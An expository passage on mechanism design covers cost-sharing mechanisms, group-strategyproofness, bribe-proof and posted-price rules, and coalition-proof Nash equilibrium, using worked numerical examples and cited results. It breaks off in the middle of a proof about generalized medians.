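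Now suppose the users have a fixed ranking, and the lowest-ranked user being served pays the full 12 dollars while the others pay nothing. These shares are also cross-monotonic. If all three users value the service at 11.90 dollars, each in turn becomes the lowest-ranked and refuses to pay, so no one is served and 23.70 dollars of welfare is lost. With equal shares, all three would have received the service for 4 dollars each.

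No other budget-balanced shares have a smaller worst-case loss than Shapley shares. Suppose people join the group one at a time, and we add up each newcomer's share on arrival. The worst-case loss is the largest such total over all orders of arrival, minus the cost of serving everyone. The average total over all orders is the same for every budget-balanced table of shares, because each member of a group is equally often its newcomer and the members' shares add up to the group's cost. In the example, this average is 22 dollars. Equal shares give 22 in every order, while the ranking gives totals from 12 to 36. Shapley shares give the same total in every order, so their largest total equals the average, which any other table exceeds in at least one order.

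When n people share a fixed cost equally, the worst-case loss grows slowly with n. It can approach Hₙ − 1 times the cost, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For a cost of 12 dollars, this is 13 dollars with four people and about 50 dollars with 100. Under the ranking, the loss with 100 people can approach 1,188 dollars.

Roughgarden and Sundararajan extend this analysis to costs that are not submodular. They define the *summability* of the shares as the largest total of newcomers' shares relative to the cost of the group. If the summability is α, a Moulin mechanism that covers its cost loses at most α − 1 times the cost of serving the efficient group. They measure the loss against cost because no strategyproof rule that roughly balances its budget can guarantee a fixed percentage of the possible welfare, as the case where nobody gets the service suggests. A percentage guarantee is possible when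 values are well above cost. For example, if the three people's values add up to at least 32 dollars, the possible welfare is at least 20 dollars and the loss is at most 10, so the mechanism achieves at least half of the possible welfare.

For submodular costs, Shapley shares have a summability of at most H_k, where k is the number of people in the efficient group. The guarantee is weaker for the *Steiner tree problem*, which connects people to a network by the cheapest set of links. The loss relative to cost can then grow with the square of log k under any Moulin mechanism that recovers a fixed fraction of the cost. For facility location, where the cost covers opening depots and reaching customers from them, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2018) show in *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* that a growth rate of log k is achievable.

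A designer with some outside funding can reduce the loss by quoting prices that add up to less than the full cost. If the quotes in the 12-dollar example are halved, the people with values of 11.90, 5.90 and 3.90 all accept a price of 2 dollars, and a subsidy covers the other 6. But three people who each value the service at 2 dollars would also accept, and the service would then cost 12 dollars and be worth only 6. Roughgarden and Sundararajan count both kinds of waste by adding the cost of the service to the value that excluded people would have got from it. For submodular costs, dividing the Shapley shares by about √(log n) keeps this sum within a factor of order √(log n) of its minimum. No Moulin mechanism can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly with n, however little of the cost it recovers.

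### Services whose cost the shares cannot recover

Suppose a taxi costs 12 dollars and seats two passengers. One or two people can travel for 12 dollars, but three need a second taxi, which brings the cost to 24. If the shares are cross-monotonic, any two of the three together pay at most the 12 dollars they would pay by themselves. Adding up the three pairs counts each person twice, so the three people pay at most 18 dollars in total, or 75% of the cost. *Cost Sharing Schemes* (Immorlica and Sabharwal, 2005) gives this example in abstract form. The cost is not submodular, because the third passenger adds 12 dollars while the second adds nothing.

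Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) show in *Limitations of cross-monotonic cost-sharing schemes* that, for several standard problems, cross-monotonic shares can recover only a limited fraction of the cost. One such problem is *edge cover*, in which people can share a unit of service only with certain partners. Suppose that a ticket costs 1 dollar and admits one adult and one child, and that there are n adults and n children. When one adult and one child go together, their shares add up to at most 1 dollar, so either the adults or the children pay at most 50 cents on average over all such pairs. If it is the children, they must pay at most 50 cents on average when paired with some particular adult. Now suppose that this adult takes all n children, which requires n tickets. By cross-monotonicity, the children pay at most n/2 dollars in total and the adult at most 1. With 100 children, the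 shares recover at most 51 of the 100 dollars, and the limit on the fraction recovered approaches one half as n grows.

For facility location, no Moulin mechanism can guarantee recovering more than a third of the cost. The proof uses a large fixed group of customers and a much larger number of newcomers. For each newcomer, there is a depot site near that newcomer and the whole fixed group, but far from the other newcomers. Opening a depot costs 3, serving a nearby customer costs 1, and serving a distant one costs 3. If only one newcomer joins the fixed group, the cost is little more than 1 per person. If all the newcomers join, each adds about 3 to the cost, because opening a separate depot for a newcomer and serving them from it would cost 4. An averaging argument shows that in some case of this kind, the newcomers' shares still average only about 1. A method devised by Martin Pál and Éva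 Tardos always recovers at least a third of the cost, so the limit is exact. Tripling its prices would always cover the cost, but would sometimes charge people three times what the service costs.

### Fence monotonicity

These limits apply to cross-monotonic shares, but other shares can also make a rule strongly group-strategyproof. Immorlica and Pountourakis (2012), in *On Budget-Balanced Group-Strategyproof Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, construct a strongly group-strategyproof rule for edge cover that recovers the full cost with shares that are not cross-monotonic. They also give a case in which no strongly group-strategyproof rule, whatever shares it uses, recovers more than 18/19 of the cost.

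Pountourakis and Vidali (2018), in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, identify exactly which cost shares a group-strategyproof mechanism can use, for any cost function. The shares must satisfy a condition called *fence monotonicity*, which applies to every pair of groups L and U where L is part or all of U. For a given pair, a person's floor is the lowest share they pay in any group that contains all of L and nobody outside U. Fence monotonicity requires three things of every such pair.

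- In at least one of these groups, every member pays their floor.
- For each person in U but not in L, at least one of these groups includes that person and charges all its members outside L their floors.
- If some group inside U that lacks part of L charges one of its members less than their floor, then one or more of the missing members of L can join that group and pay exactly their own floors.

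Cross-monotonic shares always satisfy these requirements. Everyone in U pays their floor when the rule serves all of U, and nobody pays less when it serves a smaller group.

An example by Pountourakis and Vidali shows what can go wrong without the first requirement. Each of four people pays 30 dollars for a service, with two exceptions. Person 1 pays 20 if the rule serves exactly persons 1, 2 and 3, and person 2 pays 20 if it serves exactly persons 1, 2 and 4. Persons 1 and 2 bid high enough to be sure of the service, and persons 3 and 4 value it at exactly 30 dollars. The rule never charges both person 1 and person 2 only 20, so at least one of them pays 30. If person 1 pays 30, person 4 can withdraw while person 3 bids high enough to be sure of the service. Person 1 then pays 20, and persons 3 and 4 are no worse off because they are indifferent between paying 30 dollars for the service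 and going without it. If person 2 pays 30, person 3 can withdraw while person 4 bids high, which lowers person 2's payment to 20.

Besides setting the right shares, the rule must choose the served group and break ties in a suitable way. Pountourakis and Vidali do not know a fast general method for computing the result. They show that for some families of cost functions, every strongly group-strategyproof rule performs arbitrarily badly.

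### Acyclic mechanisms

Designers can recover more of the cost if they settle for weak group-strategyproofness. Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms*, change one detail of Moulin's procedure. An *acyclic mechanism* makes offers in an order chosen by the designer, instead of quoting prices to all the candidates at once. As soon as someone refuses, the round ends and a new one begins without that person. Candidates later in the order never hear the prices they would have faced in the abandoned round.

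Suppose a mechanic charges 6 dollars to repair one bicycle but 18 to repair two, because the second requires overtime. Ann's share is always 6 dollars. Bob's is 6 if he is the only customer and 12 if Ann is a customer too, so the shares are not cross-monotonic. Ann values a repair at 3 dollars and Bob values one at 8.

If Ann gets the first offer, she refuses to pay 6 dollars. The round ends, and Bob accepts an offer of 6 in the next one. If Bob gets the first offer, he refuses to pay 12 and drops out, and then Ann refuses too. Bob could have gained 2 dollars by bidding 12, because he would have stayed in until Ann left and his price fell to 6. So the mechanism is strategyproof when Ann gets the first offer but not when Bob does.

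Mehta and colleagues give a general condition for a suitable order. When someone leaves, the shares of people earlier in the order must stay the same, and the shares of people who receive their offers at the same time as the person leaving must not fall. The shares of people later in the order can change in any way. This ensures that nobody receives a lower offer than one they have already had.

Weak group-strategyproofness then follows as it does for obviously strategyproof mechanisms. The first coalition member to lie cannot gain, because they either drop out or face only prices above their value from then on.

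The strong standard can fail when someone is indifferent. If Ann values a repair at exactly 6 dollars and Bob values one at 15, both get repairs, and Ann pays 6 while Bob pays 12. Ann is no worse off if she refuses the offer, and her refusal cuts Bob's price to 6.

The table compares the fraction of the cost that the two kinds of mechanism can recover from k people, using results that Mehta and colleagues collected or proved. In *set cover*, each available package serves a particular set of people at a fixed price. *Vertex cover* is a special case in which each person corresponds to a link in a network and needs a facility at one end of that link.

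| Problem | Most that any Moulin mechanism can guarantee | What an acyclic mechanism guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | Shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3) | 1/2 |
| Set cover | Shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k | Shrinks no faster than 1/log k |
| Facility location | 1/3 | About 62% |
| Steiner tree | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gain is large for the two covering problems, moderate for facility location and zero for Steiner trees. Acyclic mechanisms are also easier to design, because many standard algorithms for finding a cheap way to provide a service already produce suitable cost shares and an order for making offers.

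A designer who needs to deter only individual misreporting has even more freedom. Georgiou and Swamy, in *Black-Box Reductions for Cost-Sharing Mechanism Design*, show that for any cost function that never falls as more people join, some strategyproof rule recovers the full cost. The rule also keeps the cost plus the value lost by excluded people within a factor of order log n of the minimum. They select a group with an efficient Clarke–Groves mechanism, run Moulin's procedure on that group with equal shares, and then set prices that make honesty best for each individual. They explicitly do not consider coalitions.

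### Several services and repeated rounds

When people can buy several services, a bidder may want one only if it comes with another, so a single number can't describe what they want. *Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains* (2019) extends rising-price mechanisms to this setting by requiring shares to be monotonic only along the sequence of offers the mechanism makes. Under certain conditions on costs, these mechanisms are weakly group-strategyproof and recover at least a fixed fraction of the cost. If both the costs and people's values are submodular and depend only on how many people or services are involved, the mechanisms recover the full cost, and the cost plus the value lost by excluded people is at most Hₙ times the minimum.

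In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) use Moulin's mechanism in a setting where real payments would be inappropriate. Several research groups share a telescope that can run only for a limited number of periods, and any number of them can use the data from each period. Each group receives a budget of artificial credits proportional to its fair share. In every period, the groups bid credits in a Moulin mechanism, which determines whether the telescope runs and which groups can access the data.

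Credits have value only in later periods, so a group has to ration them. Onyeze and colleagues study groups that divide their true value by a constant chosen to make their credits last until the end. The researchers consider this strategy natural for automated bidders and AI agents. They prove that an approximate equilibrium in such strategies exists, meaning that no single participant can gain much by switching to any other strategy.

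The equilibrium outcome is also close to the *core*, meaning that no coalition could make all its members much better off by pooling its fair share of the periods and choosing when to run the telescope. The possible shortfall depends on Hₙ − 1, the same figure that limits the welfare loss when people share a fixed cost once. These guarantees do not rule out a coalition gaining by coordinating its bids over many periods, because the core guarantee concerns only what a coalition could get by separating from the others, and the equilibrium guarantee covers only one participant changing strategy at a time.

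## Indifferent members, side payments and the impossibility results

Moulin mechanisms meet the strong standard, but a small bribe can defeat them. In the 12-dollar example with values of 7, 7 and 3, either of the first two people could profitably pay the third 1.50 dollars to bid 4. A coalition can also get free help from someone who doesn't care about the outcome. The strong standard covers this kind of help but not bribes. Few voting rules prevent manipulation through free help, and few rules of any kind prevent it when bribes are possible.

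### Borrowing an indifferent person's vote

Five people choose between x and y by majority vote, with ties going to y. Two prefer x, two prefer y, and the fifth is indifferent and abstains, so y wins. If the fifth votes for x instead, x wins three to two. The supporters of x gain and the fifth voter loses nothing, so majority rule is not strongly group-strategyproof. It still meets the weak standard, because the supporters of x cannot win without the help of a voter who gains nothing.

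Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, shows that with more than two voters, the only rules that meet the strong standard are constant rules, which ignore all reports, and what Manjunath calls consensus rules. Barberà and colleagues call the latter *veto rules* and extend the result to rules that only ever return one of two options from a longer list. A veto rule returns one option, say y, if anybody prefers it, and x if nobody prefers y but somebody prefers x. If everyone is indifferent, it can return either. The result assumes only that each person may prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent.

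The argument relies on an observation that Barberà and colleagues make about indifferent voters.

1. Suppose some voters prefer x, others prefer y, and an indifferent voter's report could change the outcome. The losing side could then get that voter's help at no cost. Under a strongly group-strategyproof rule, an indifferent voter therefore never affects the outcome while others disagree.
2. Anyone might be indifferent. So once one person reports preferring x and another reports preferring y, nobody else's report can matter.
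3. Suppose y wins when Ann reports y and Bob reports x. Carol's report makes no difference, so let her report x as well. Ann and Carol now disagree, so Bob's report no longer matters, and y wins whenever Ann reports y and Carol reports x. Swapping people in this way shows that y wins every time voters disagree.

In a town of 10,000 people, a single resident who prefers y therefore outweighs 9,999 who prefer x. Even a slightly different unanimity rule, one that requires everyone's active support for x, fails. An indifferent resident blocks x by reporting honestly and can help the others by pretending to want it.

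With only two voters, neither can get help from a third, so one more kind of rule is possible. It follows voter 1's preference unless voter 1 is indifferent, and then it follows voter 2's. This rule fails when there is a third voter. If voter 1 is indifferent, voter 2 prefers x and voter 3 prefers y, voter 1 can help voter 3 by claiming to prefer y.

If nobody can be indifferent, majority rule meets the strong standard too. A designer who must allow for indifference can settle for the weak standard, which allows quota rules with a default for cases of indifference. *On strategy proof social choice between two alternatives* shows that these are the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and can return either option.

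### Indifferent members on a single scale

The median rule meets the strong standard even when people are indifferent between points on opposite sides of their best point. De and colleagues also allow people who are indifferent among all points on the line, and interpret them as abstaining or answering "none of the above."

Suppose the club member who wanted a fee of 10 dollars stops caring about the fee, which leaves best points of 20, 30, 60 and 80. If that member reports being indifferent, the club ignores the report and takes the lower of the two middle reports, so the fee is 30. If the indifferent member instead reports 100, the fee rises to 60. The members at 60 and 80 both gain, and the indifferent member loses nothing.

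De and colleagues prove that with three or more people, only *target rules with a default* prevent this. Such a rule has two fixed numbers, a target and a default. If everyone is indifferent, the rule returns the default. Otherwise, it returns the target if that lies between the lowest and highest best points, and the best point nearest the target if it doesn't. With a target of 50, the club's fee is 50 whatever the indifferent member reports. If the others instead want 60, 70, 80 and 90, the fee is 60, and the indifferent member could only lower the fee, which nobody wants.

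The theorem assumes that each point on the line is the outcome for some set of reports, and that no two people can lie in a way that helps one without hurting the other. These assumptions imply that the rule is efficient and treats people alike. Larger coalitions cannot manipulate target rules either, so the same rules qualify if protection against those coalitions is also required.

The proof resembles the one for two options. Suppose one person's best point is at the bottom of the scale and another's is at the top. If an indifferent third person could move the outcome, one of the other two would welcome the move and could ask for it. So no third person's report can affect the outcome. Swapping people then shows that the outcome is the same whoever is at the two ends, and this outcome is the target.

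A target rule lacks most of what makes the median attractive. If 99 members want a fee of 10 and one wants 60, a target of 50 produces a fee of 50, while the median is 10. If the domain excludes members who are indifferent among all options, all the generalized medians meet the strong standard again.

The median of the remaining reports also becomes possible again if we keep these people but require only weak group-strategyproofness. De and colleagues show that every efficient, strategyproof rule on this domain meets the weak standard. But a rule can meet that standard without being efficient. They describe one that follows person 1 and, if person 1 is indifferent, lets person 2 choose only between the two ends of the scale. If person 2 is the only one who cares and wants the midpoint, the rule still picks an end. With several dimensions and preferences based on straight-line distance, the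 only deterministic unanimous rules that meet even the weak standard are dictatorships.

### Joint lies under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism is the Clarke–Groves scheme that two small bidders could manipulate in the two-item auction. For a public project, each person reports the project's value to them minus their share of the cost. The project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the total loss that the change causes the others, according to their reports.

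Suppose the true net values are +1, +1 and −5 dollars. They add up to −3, so the project should not go ahead. Person 3 reports honestly in every row of the table.

| Persons 1 and 2 report | Total of all three reports | Does the project go ahead? | Persons 1 and 2 pay | Persons 1 and 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −3 | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 10 and 1 | 6 | Yes | 4 and 0 | −3 and 1 |
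| 10 and 10 | 15 | Yes | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If person 1 exaggerates alone, the report changes the decision, and person 1 pays 4 dollars, the others' combined loss. If persons 1 and 2 both exaggerate, the project would go ahead even if one of their reports were removed, so neither report changes the decision and neither person pays. Each gains 1 dollar, person 3 loses 5, and the mechanism collects nothing. Persons 1 and 2 both gain without paying one another, so the mechanism fails even the weak standard.

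A like-minded coalition cannot gain under a strategyproof rule. Persons 1 and 2 value the project equally, but their preferences differ once we include payments, because each cares only about their own. Person 2's exaggeration saves person 1 a payment of 4 dollars, which does not benefit person 2. The result about like-minded coalitions therefore protects a rule that chooses only a common outcome, but not one that also sets individual payments.

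Colluders in auctions usually understate their values. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) studies VCG auctions of identical items to bidders who each want one. Colluders who can pay one another and pass items around do best if each bids either their true value or zero. This does not hurt the other bidders, who may pay less or win more often, but it can reduce the seller's revenue and welfare, the total value of the allocation. If all values are independent draws from the same distribution, adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders restores expected welfare to at least the maximum possible with the original bidders.

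### Rules that withstand bribes

A rule is bribe-proof if no one can gain by lying and no pair can gain by one bribing the other to lie. Schummer assumes that people value outcomes in money and can pay one another. His main theorems concern *connected* domains, where any admissible valuation can be changed gradually into any other without leaving the domain.

- If the set of outcomes is finite and the domain is connected, one person's report never affects another's payoff under a bribe-proof rule. This also holds for infinitely many outcomes if the gradual change can be smooth.
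- Suppose also that, for any admissible valuation and any outcome, there is another admissible valuation that makes that outcome more attractive relative to every other one. A bribe-proof rule is then constant, with the same outcome and the same payments whatever people report.

Suppose a person's report can switch the outcome from x to y. As their valuation changes gradually from favoring x to favoring y, it passes a point where they are indifferent between the two, counting any payments the rule makes. Close to that point, a bribe of 1 cent is enough to change the report. Anyone else who gains more than a cent from the switch would profit by paying the bribe. A bribe-proof rule can therefore let a person's report change the outcome only when the change doesn't affect anyone else's payoff.

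Connectedness thus guarantees that, wherever it matters, a person can be nearly indifferent and therefore cheap to bribe. When each person has only two possible values, a bribe may have to cover the gap between them. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) constructs bribe-proof rules for these cases that do respond to reports. For several natural problems, these are the only such rules possible, and none exist on more general domains. Schummer's second theorem does not depend on all its technical conditions. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) proves that the rule must be constant without requiring a finite set of outcomes or smooth changes, and with a weaker version of the condition about making outcomes more attractive.

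Rules that respond to reports are also possible when people have no stake in some of the decisions. In an example from Schummer, two office neighbors each have an air conditioner. The first neighbor's is noisy and costs the second 1 dollar in annoyance, while the second's is silent. The first may run the noisy one by paying the second 1 dollar, and the second decides freely about the silent one. Neither has any reason to bribe the other, because the payment exactly covers the annoyance and the silent machine doesn't affect the first neighbor. The second theorem excludes this case by assuming that each person could care about either machine.

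The median rule is bribe-proof if every member loses the same amount for each dollar between the fee and their best point. In the original club, with best points of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80, the member at 30 could raise the fee to 40 by reporting 40. The member at 30 would lose as much as the member at 60 would gain, so no bribe could leave both better off. But if the member at 60 cared twice as much about each dollar of distance, that member would gain more than the member at 30 would lose, and a bribe could benefit both. Restricting fees to whole numbers also makes bribery possible, because a median member whose best point is 30.5 is indifferent between 30 and 31 and would accept the smallest bribe.

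Bribe-proofness also rules out only bribes by a single member. Even when everyone's losses grow at the same rate, the members at 60 and 80 each gain 10 dollars if the fee rises from 30 to 40. If they pay the member at 30 a total of 12 dollars, all three are better off.

Schummer notes that the theorems hold even when bribes are costly to transfer, as long as a fixed fraction of each bribe, however small, reaches the recipient. The assumptions that the partners know each other's valuations and trust each other to keep the deal matter more.

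A briber who doesn't know other people's valuations can be cheated. If the briber offers money to anyone with valuation A who will report valuation B, someone whose true valuation is B can pretend to have valuation A, collect the bribe, and then truthfully report B. Schummer describes a 1996 result by Jacques Crémer for Clarke–Groves mechanisms with two outcomes. Some of these mechanisms cannot be manipulated by any pair whose members don't know each other's valuations and must agree on a scheme in which neither can gain by lying. Three people can always manipulate these mechanisms, but two of the three can then manipulate the group's scheme at the third's expense.

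*Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* shows that simple bribes can succeed in a second-price auction even when the bidders don't know each other's values, and that the item may then go to a bidder who values it less.

### Posted prices

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, ask which rules can resist coalitions whose members may all lie and pay one another. As in cost sharing, each person either gets a service or doesn't, and nobody pays without being served or pays more than their bid. A rule is *t-truthful* if no coalition of up to t people can raise its members' total gain by lying, whatever the outsiders bid. For randomized rules, the theorem below uses the expected total gain.

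They prove that for any t of at least 2, a rule is t-truthful exactly when it is a *posted-price* rule. Such a rule offers each person a price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid, and the person accepts or refuses it. A random rule may draw the price by lottery, as long as other people's bids don't affect a person's chance of being served. A rule that protects against collusion by pairs therefore also protects against collusion by larger coalitions, which is not true without payments.

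For one direction, if a member's bid cannot affect anyone else, that member can help the coalition only by maximizing their own gain, which truthful bidding does. For the other direction, suppose person i raises their bid from v to b, which raises their probability of being served from p to q.

1. If v is i's true value, the lie costs i at most (b − v)(q − p) in expectation. If no pair can profit, person j cannot gain more than this from i's lie.
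2. Now divide the increase into k equal steps. Person i might truly have the value at the start of any step, so the limit in step 1 applies to each one separately. Adding up the limits gives (b − v)(q − p)/k for the whole increase.
3. As k grows, this total shrinks to zero, so j cannot gain at all. The same argument for a reduction from b to v shows that j cannot lose either, so i's bid has no effect on j.

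As in Schummer's theorem, the argument needs values that can change gradually, so that small changes in a bid are cheap to buy.

Posted prices can be very inefficient. Suppose a seller has one item and wants to guarantee at least 1/c of the highest possible expected welfare, where c is a whole number. If only one of c + 1 bidders values the item, at 1 dollar, that bidder must get it with probability at least 1/c. Others' bids can't affect this probability, so if all the bidders value the item at 1 dollar, each still gets it with probability at least 1/c. The expected number of items sold is at least (c + 1)/c, which is more than one, so the seller can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest possible expected welfare.

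A seller can lose revenue even when it can make unlimited copies at no cost. If buyers' values can range from 1 to h dollars, Goldberg and Hartline show that no posted-price rule can guarantee more than 1/ln h of what the best single price would earn in hindsight. For values up to 1,000 dollars, this is about 14%.

They recover much of the loss by allowing a small chance that collusion succeeds. One of their auctions counts how many bidders would pay each candidate price, rounds each count down to a point on a randomly placed grid, and charges the price that would raise the most revenue according to the rounded counts. A few colluders can change a large count only slightly, so they rarely change the rounded count. If the auction considers only prices that at least ℓ people appear willing to pay, the chance that a given coalition of t people can gain is at most of order t/ℓ. The seller earns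 at least a fixed fraction of the revenue from the best price that attracts enough buyers.

Posted prices also need enough supply for everyone who accepts. Suppose a shop posts a price of 5 dollars for its only item and draws lots among those willing to pay. Two bidders value the item at 10 dollars and a third values it at 3. If the third bidder enters the draw on behalf of one of the others, that pair's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The third bidder can hand the item over after winning, and the two can share the surplus. Goldberg and Hartline's theorem doesn't cover such a draw, because one person's bid affects another's chance of winning.

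Kudva and colleagues try to avoid this with a machine-learning classifier that predicts who is colluding. Their mechanism computes a price from the bids of presumed honest bidders, serves those bidders first, and offers any remaining items to suspected colluders at the same price. No winner's bid can lower the price they pay. If the classifier is always right, honesty is best for everyone, including the coalition. However, the seller has to treat bidders unequally and rely on information that Goldberg and Hartline don't assume. Since the classifier will make mistakes, Kudva and colleagues also bound the resulting losses, and find that treating an honest bidder as a colluder does more harm than missing a colluder.

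Posted prices also appear in models with different assumptions. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) considers only collusive deals that give the participants no reason to lie to one another. With a single bidder, the rules that resist these deals and make honesty the best strategy are still posted prices that are not too high. *Multidimensional bargaining and posted prices* reaches a similar result for a buyer and a seller who trade several goods, provided the buyer gets nothing for free.

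### The price of an accomplice

One objection to the strong standard is that it assumes indifferent people will always be willing to lie to help others. Lying takes effort and may carry risk, so a person with nothing to gain may not bother. On this view, a town should not abandon majority rule just because an indifferent resident might lie as a favor to someone else.

The usual reply is that a small side payment can buy such help. Goldberg and Hartline give an example in which 100 people can share a fixed cost of 100 dollars under a Moulin mechanism. One values the service at 99 cents, 98 value it at 1 dollar, and the last values it at 100 dollars. With honest bids, the first person refuses to pay 1 dollar, the price rises, and everyone but the last person drops out, leaving that person to pay the full 100 dollars. If the first person bids 1 dollar, all 100 people pay 1 dollar each. The first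 person then loses 1 cent, which the last person can repay out of a gain of 99 dollars.

This reply is convincing wherever people can pay one another, but it supports a standard that covers payments rather than the strong standard. The first person in the example is not indifferent, and the mechanism is strongly group-strategyproof. Goldberg and Hartline also show that a designer can meet the strong standard by making a liar lose a very small amount. Their mechanism runs a second-price auction with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise offers the item to a random bidder at a random price. Suppose two bidders value the item at 100 and 80 dollars, and ε is 1 in 1,000. If the second bidder bids zero, the first almost always saves 80 dollars, while the second loses at most 4 cents on average by missing the occasional random offer. This small loss is enough to meet the strong standard against coalitions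 that coordinate on fixed bids, but Goldberg and Hartline doubt that it makes the auction much harder to manipulate in practice.

A designer who can rule out payments and favors therefore has good reason to accept the weak standard and keep majority rule or the median. Where payments are possible, a more useful question than whether some member would lose a cent is how much a successful lie would cost. The impossibility theorems do not measure this cost, because they count a rule as failing if even one profile allows a profitable lie. In a majority vote, for example, changing one member's vote matters only when the result is tied or within one vote of a tie.

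The cost also depends on whether the accomplice will keep the deal. Under a secret ballot, a voter can take a bribe and then vote as they like. A voter who prefers the original outcome has a reason to break the deal, but an indifferent voter loses nothing by keeping it.

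## Agreements that no one can enforce: coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

Group-strategyproofness rules out every profitable joint lie, even one that the partners would abandon when they voted. Serizawa objects that a designer may then reject good rules to prevent deals that the partners would have broken anyway. Game theorists had already faced this problem when they asked which agreements people will keep if they can talk but cannot sign contracts.

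### Strong Nash equilibrium

A set of strategies, one for each player, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1959, Robert Aumann extended this condition to groups. In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. A voting rule defines a game in which each voter's strategy is the preference they report. The rule is weakly group-strategyproof exactly when honest reporting is a strong Nash equilibrium at every profile of true preferences.

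Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong one, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that the game still has no strong equilibrium when the players can coordinate through a shared lottery.

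Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider Aumann's test too demanding because it can reject an agreement because of a deal that would itself break down. For example, two players might promise to cooperate instead of both defecting, but either could then raise their own payoff from 1 to 2 by breaking the promise. Since neither has a reason to keep it, the promise is a poor argument against mutual defection.

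### The recursive definition

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, assume that players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement must therefore be *self-enforcing*, meaning that its members keep it out of self-interest. It must withstand a deviation by any one player and any better deal that several members could make among themselves, provided that deal is also self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, it has to start with one player and build up to larger groups. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, state it as follows.

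- **One player.** A strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives the player more.
- **Two players.** An agreement is self-enforcing if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing agreement is strictly better for both.
- **Three players.** Hold one player's strategy fixed, and the other two are playing a two-player game. Hold two fixed, and the third is playing alone. An agreement is self-enforcing if it is coalition-proof in every one of these smaller games. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing agreement is strictly better for all three.

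The definition extends to larger games in the same way. Moreno and Wooders give an equivalent definition based on self-enforcing deviations. A change of strategy by one person is always self-enforcing. A joint change by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group of its members would gain from a further self-enforcing change. A *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* is an agreement from which no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is coalition-proof because the only change that would benefit both players, a joint switch to cooperation, is not self-enforcing.

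### Two deals that fall apart

The vote on admitting candidates a and b is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two voters cooperate by naming nobody, but each gains by breaking that agreement if the other keeps it. Every Nash equilibrium admits both candidates, so the voters have no better self-enforcing agreement than honest voting, which is therefore coalition-proof.

The trade over the town budget fails in the same way. Voters 1 and 2 want (0, 1) and (1, 0), in millions of dollars for parks and libraries, and they agree to report (0.5, 0.5). If voter 1 reports (0, 1) instead, the median for parks drops back to 0 while the median for libraries stays at 0.5. Voter 1 is then 0.5 from their best point, down from 0.71 under the deal. Voter 2 is 1.12 from theirs, farther than the distance of 1 if nobody had lied.

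No other trade between these two voters would survive either. As long as voter 3 honestly reports 0 for both items, either of them can bring spending on an item back to 0 by reporting 0 for it. Voter 1 wants nothing spent on parks and can undo that concession without changing spending on libraries. Voter 2 can likewise undo the concession on libraries without changing spending on parks. The outcome (0, 0) is the only one that leaves neither voter with a concession to undo.

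Both voters in the admission example would have preferred the outcome of the deal that collapsed. A coalition-proof rule, unlike a weakly group-strategyproof one, can therefore leave everyone worse off than necessary.

### Dominant strategies and ties

A strategy is *dominant* if it is best against anything the others do, as honesty is under a strategyproof rule. Bezalel Peleg proved in 1998 that almost all equilibria in dominant strategies are coalition-proof. This is easy to see when each player's dominant strategy is strictly better than every alternative, whatever the others do. In any joint deviation, at least one member has given up that strategy and would gain by returning to it. The joint deviation is therefore not self-enforcing, because a return by one player always is.

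Moreno and Wooders extend this to games that players can solve by elimination. In these games, repeatedly removing every strategy that is strictly worse than some alternative, whatever the other players do, leaves each player with a single strategy. This combination of strategies is coalition-proof.

The exceptions come from ties, where a deviator gains nothing by returning to the truth. Peleg showed that pivotal mechanisms, the type of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule in the earlier public project example, are not coalition-proof. In that example, two people got the project approved by both exaggerating. Either could return to the truth without changing the decision or their own payment, so neither had a reason to break the deal.

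Ties, where a voter does equally well with different ballots, are common in voting because most single ballots don't change the result. Peleg's theorem therefore doesn't settle which strategyproof voting rules are coalition-proof, and each family of rules needs its own proof.

### Medians on several issues

Peleg and Sudhölter prove that honesty is coalition-proof at every profile for generalized medians taken separately on each dimension. They assume a finite grid of outcomes and preferences without ties. They also assume that each person prefers outcome x to outcome y whenever x lies between y and that person's best point on every dimension.

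The proof assumes that the result holds for smaller groups of voters, then supposes that everyone has agreed on false reports they all prefer to honesty.

1. The agreement changes the outcome on some issue. Say it raises spending on parks. Some people who wanted no more than the honest amount must have asked for more. Let these people return to the truth about parks one at a time, starting with whoever wants the least. At some point spending falls, but not below what any of those who have switched want, so all of them gain.
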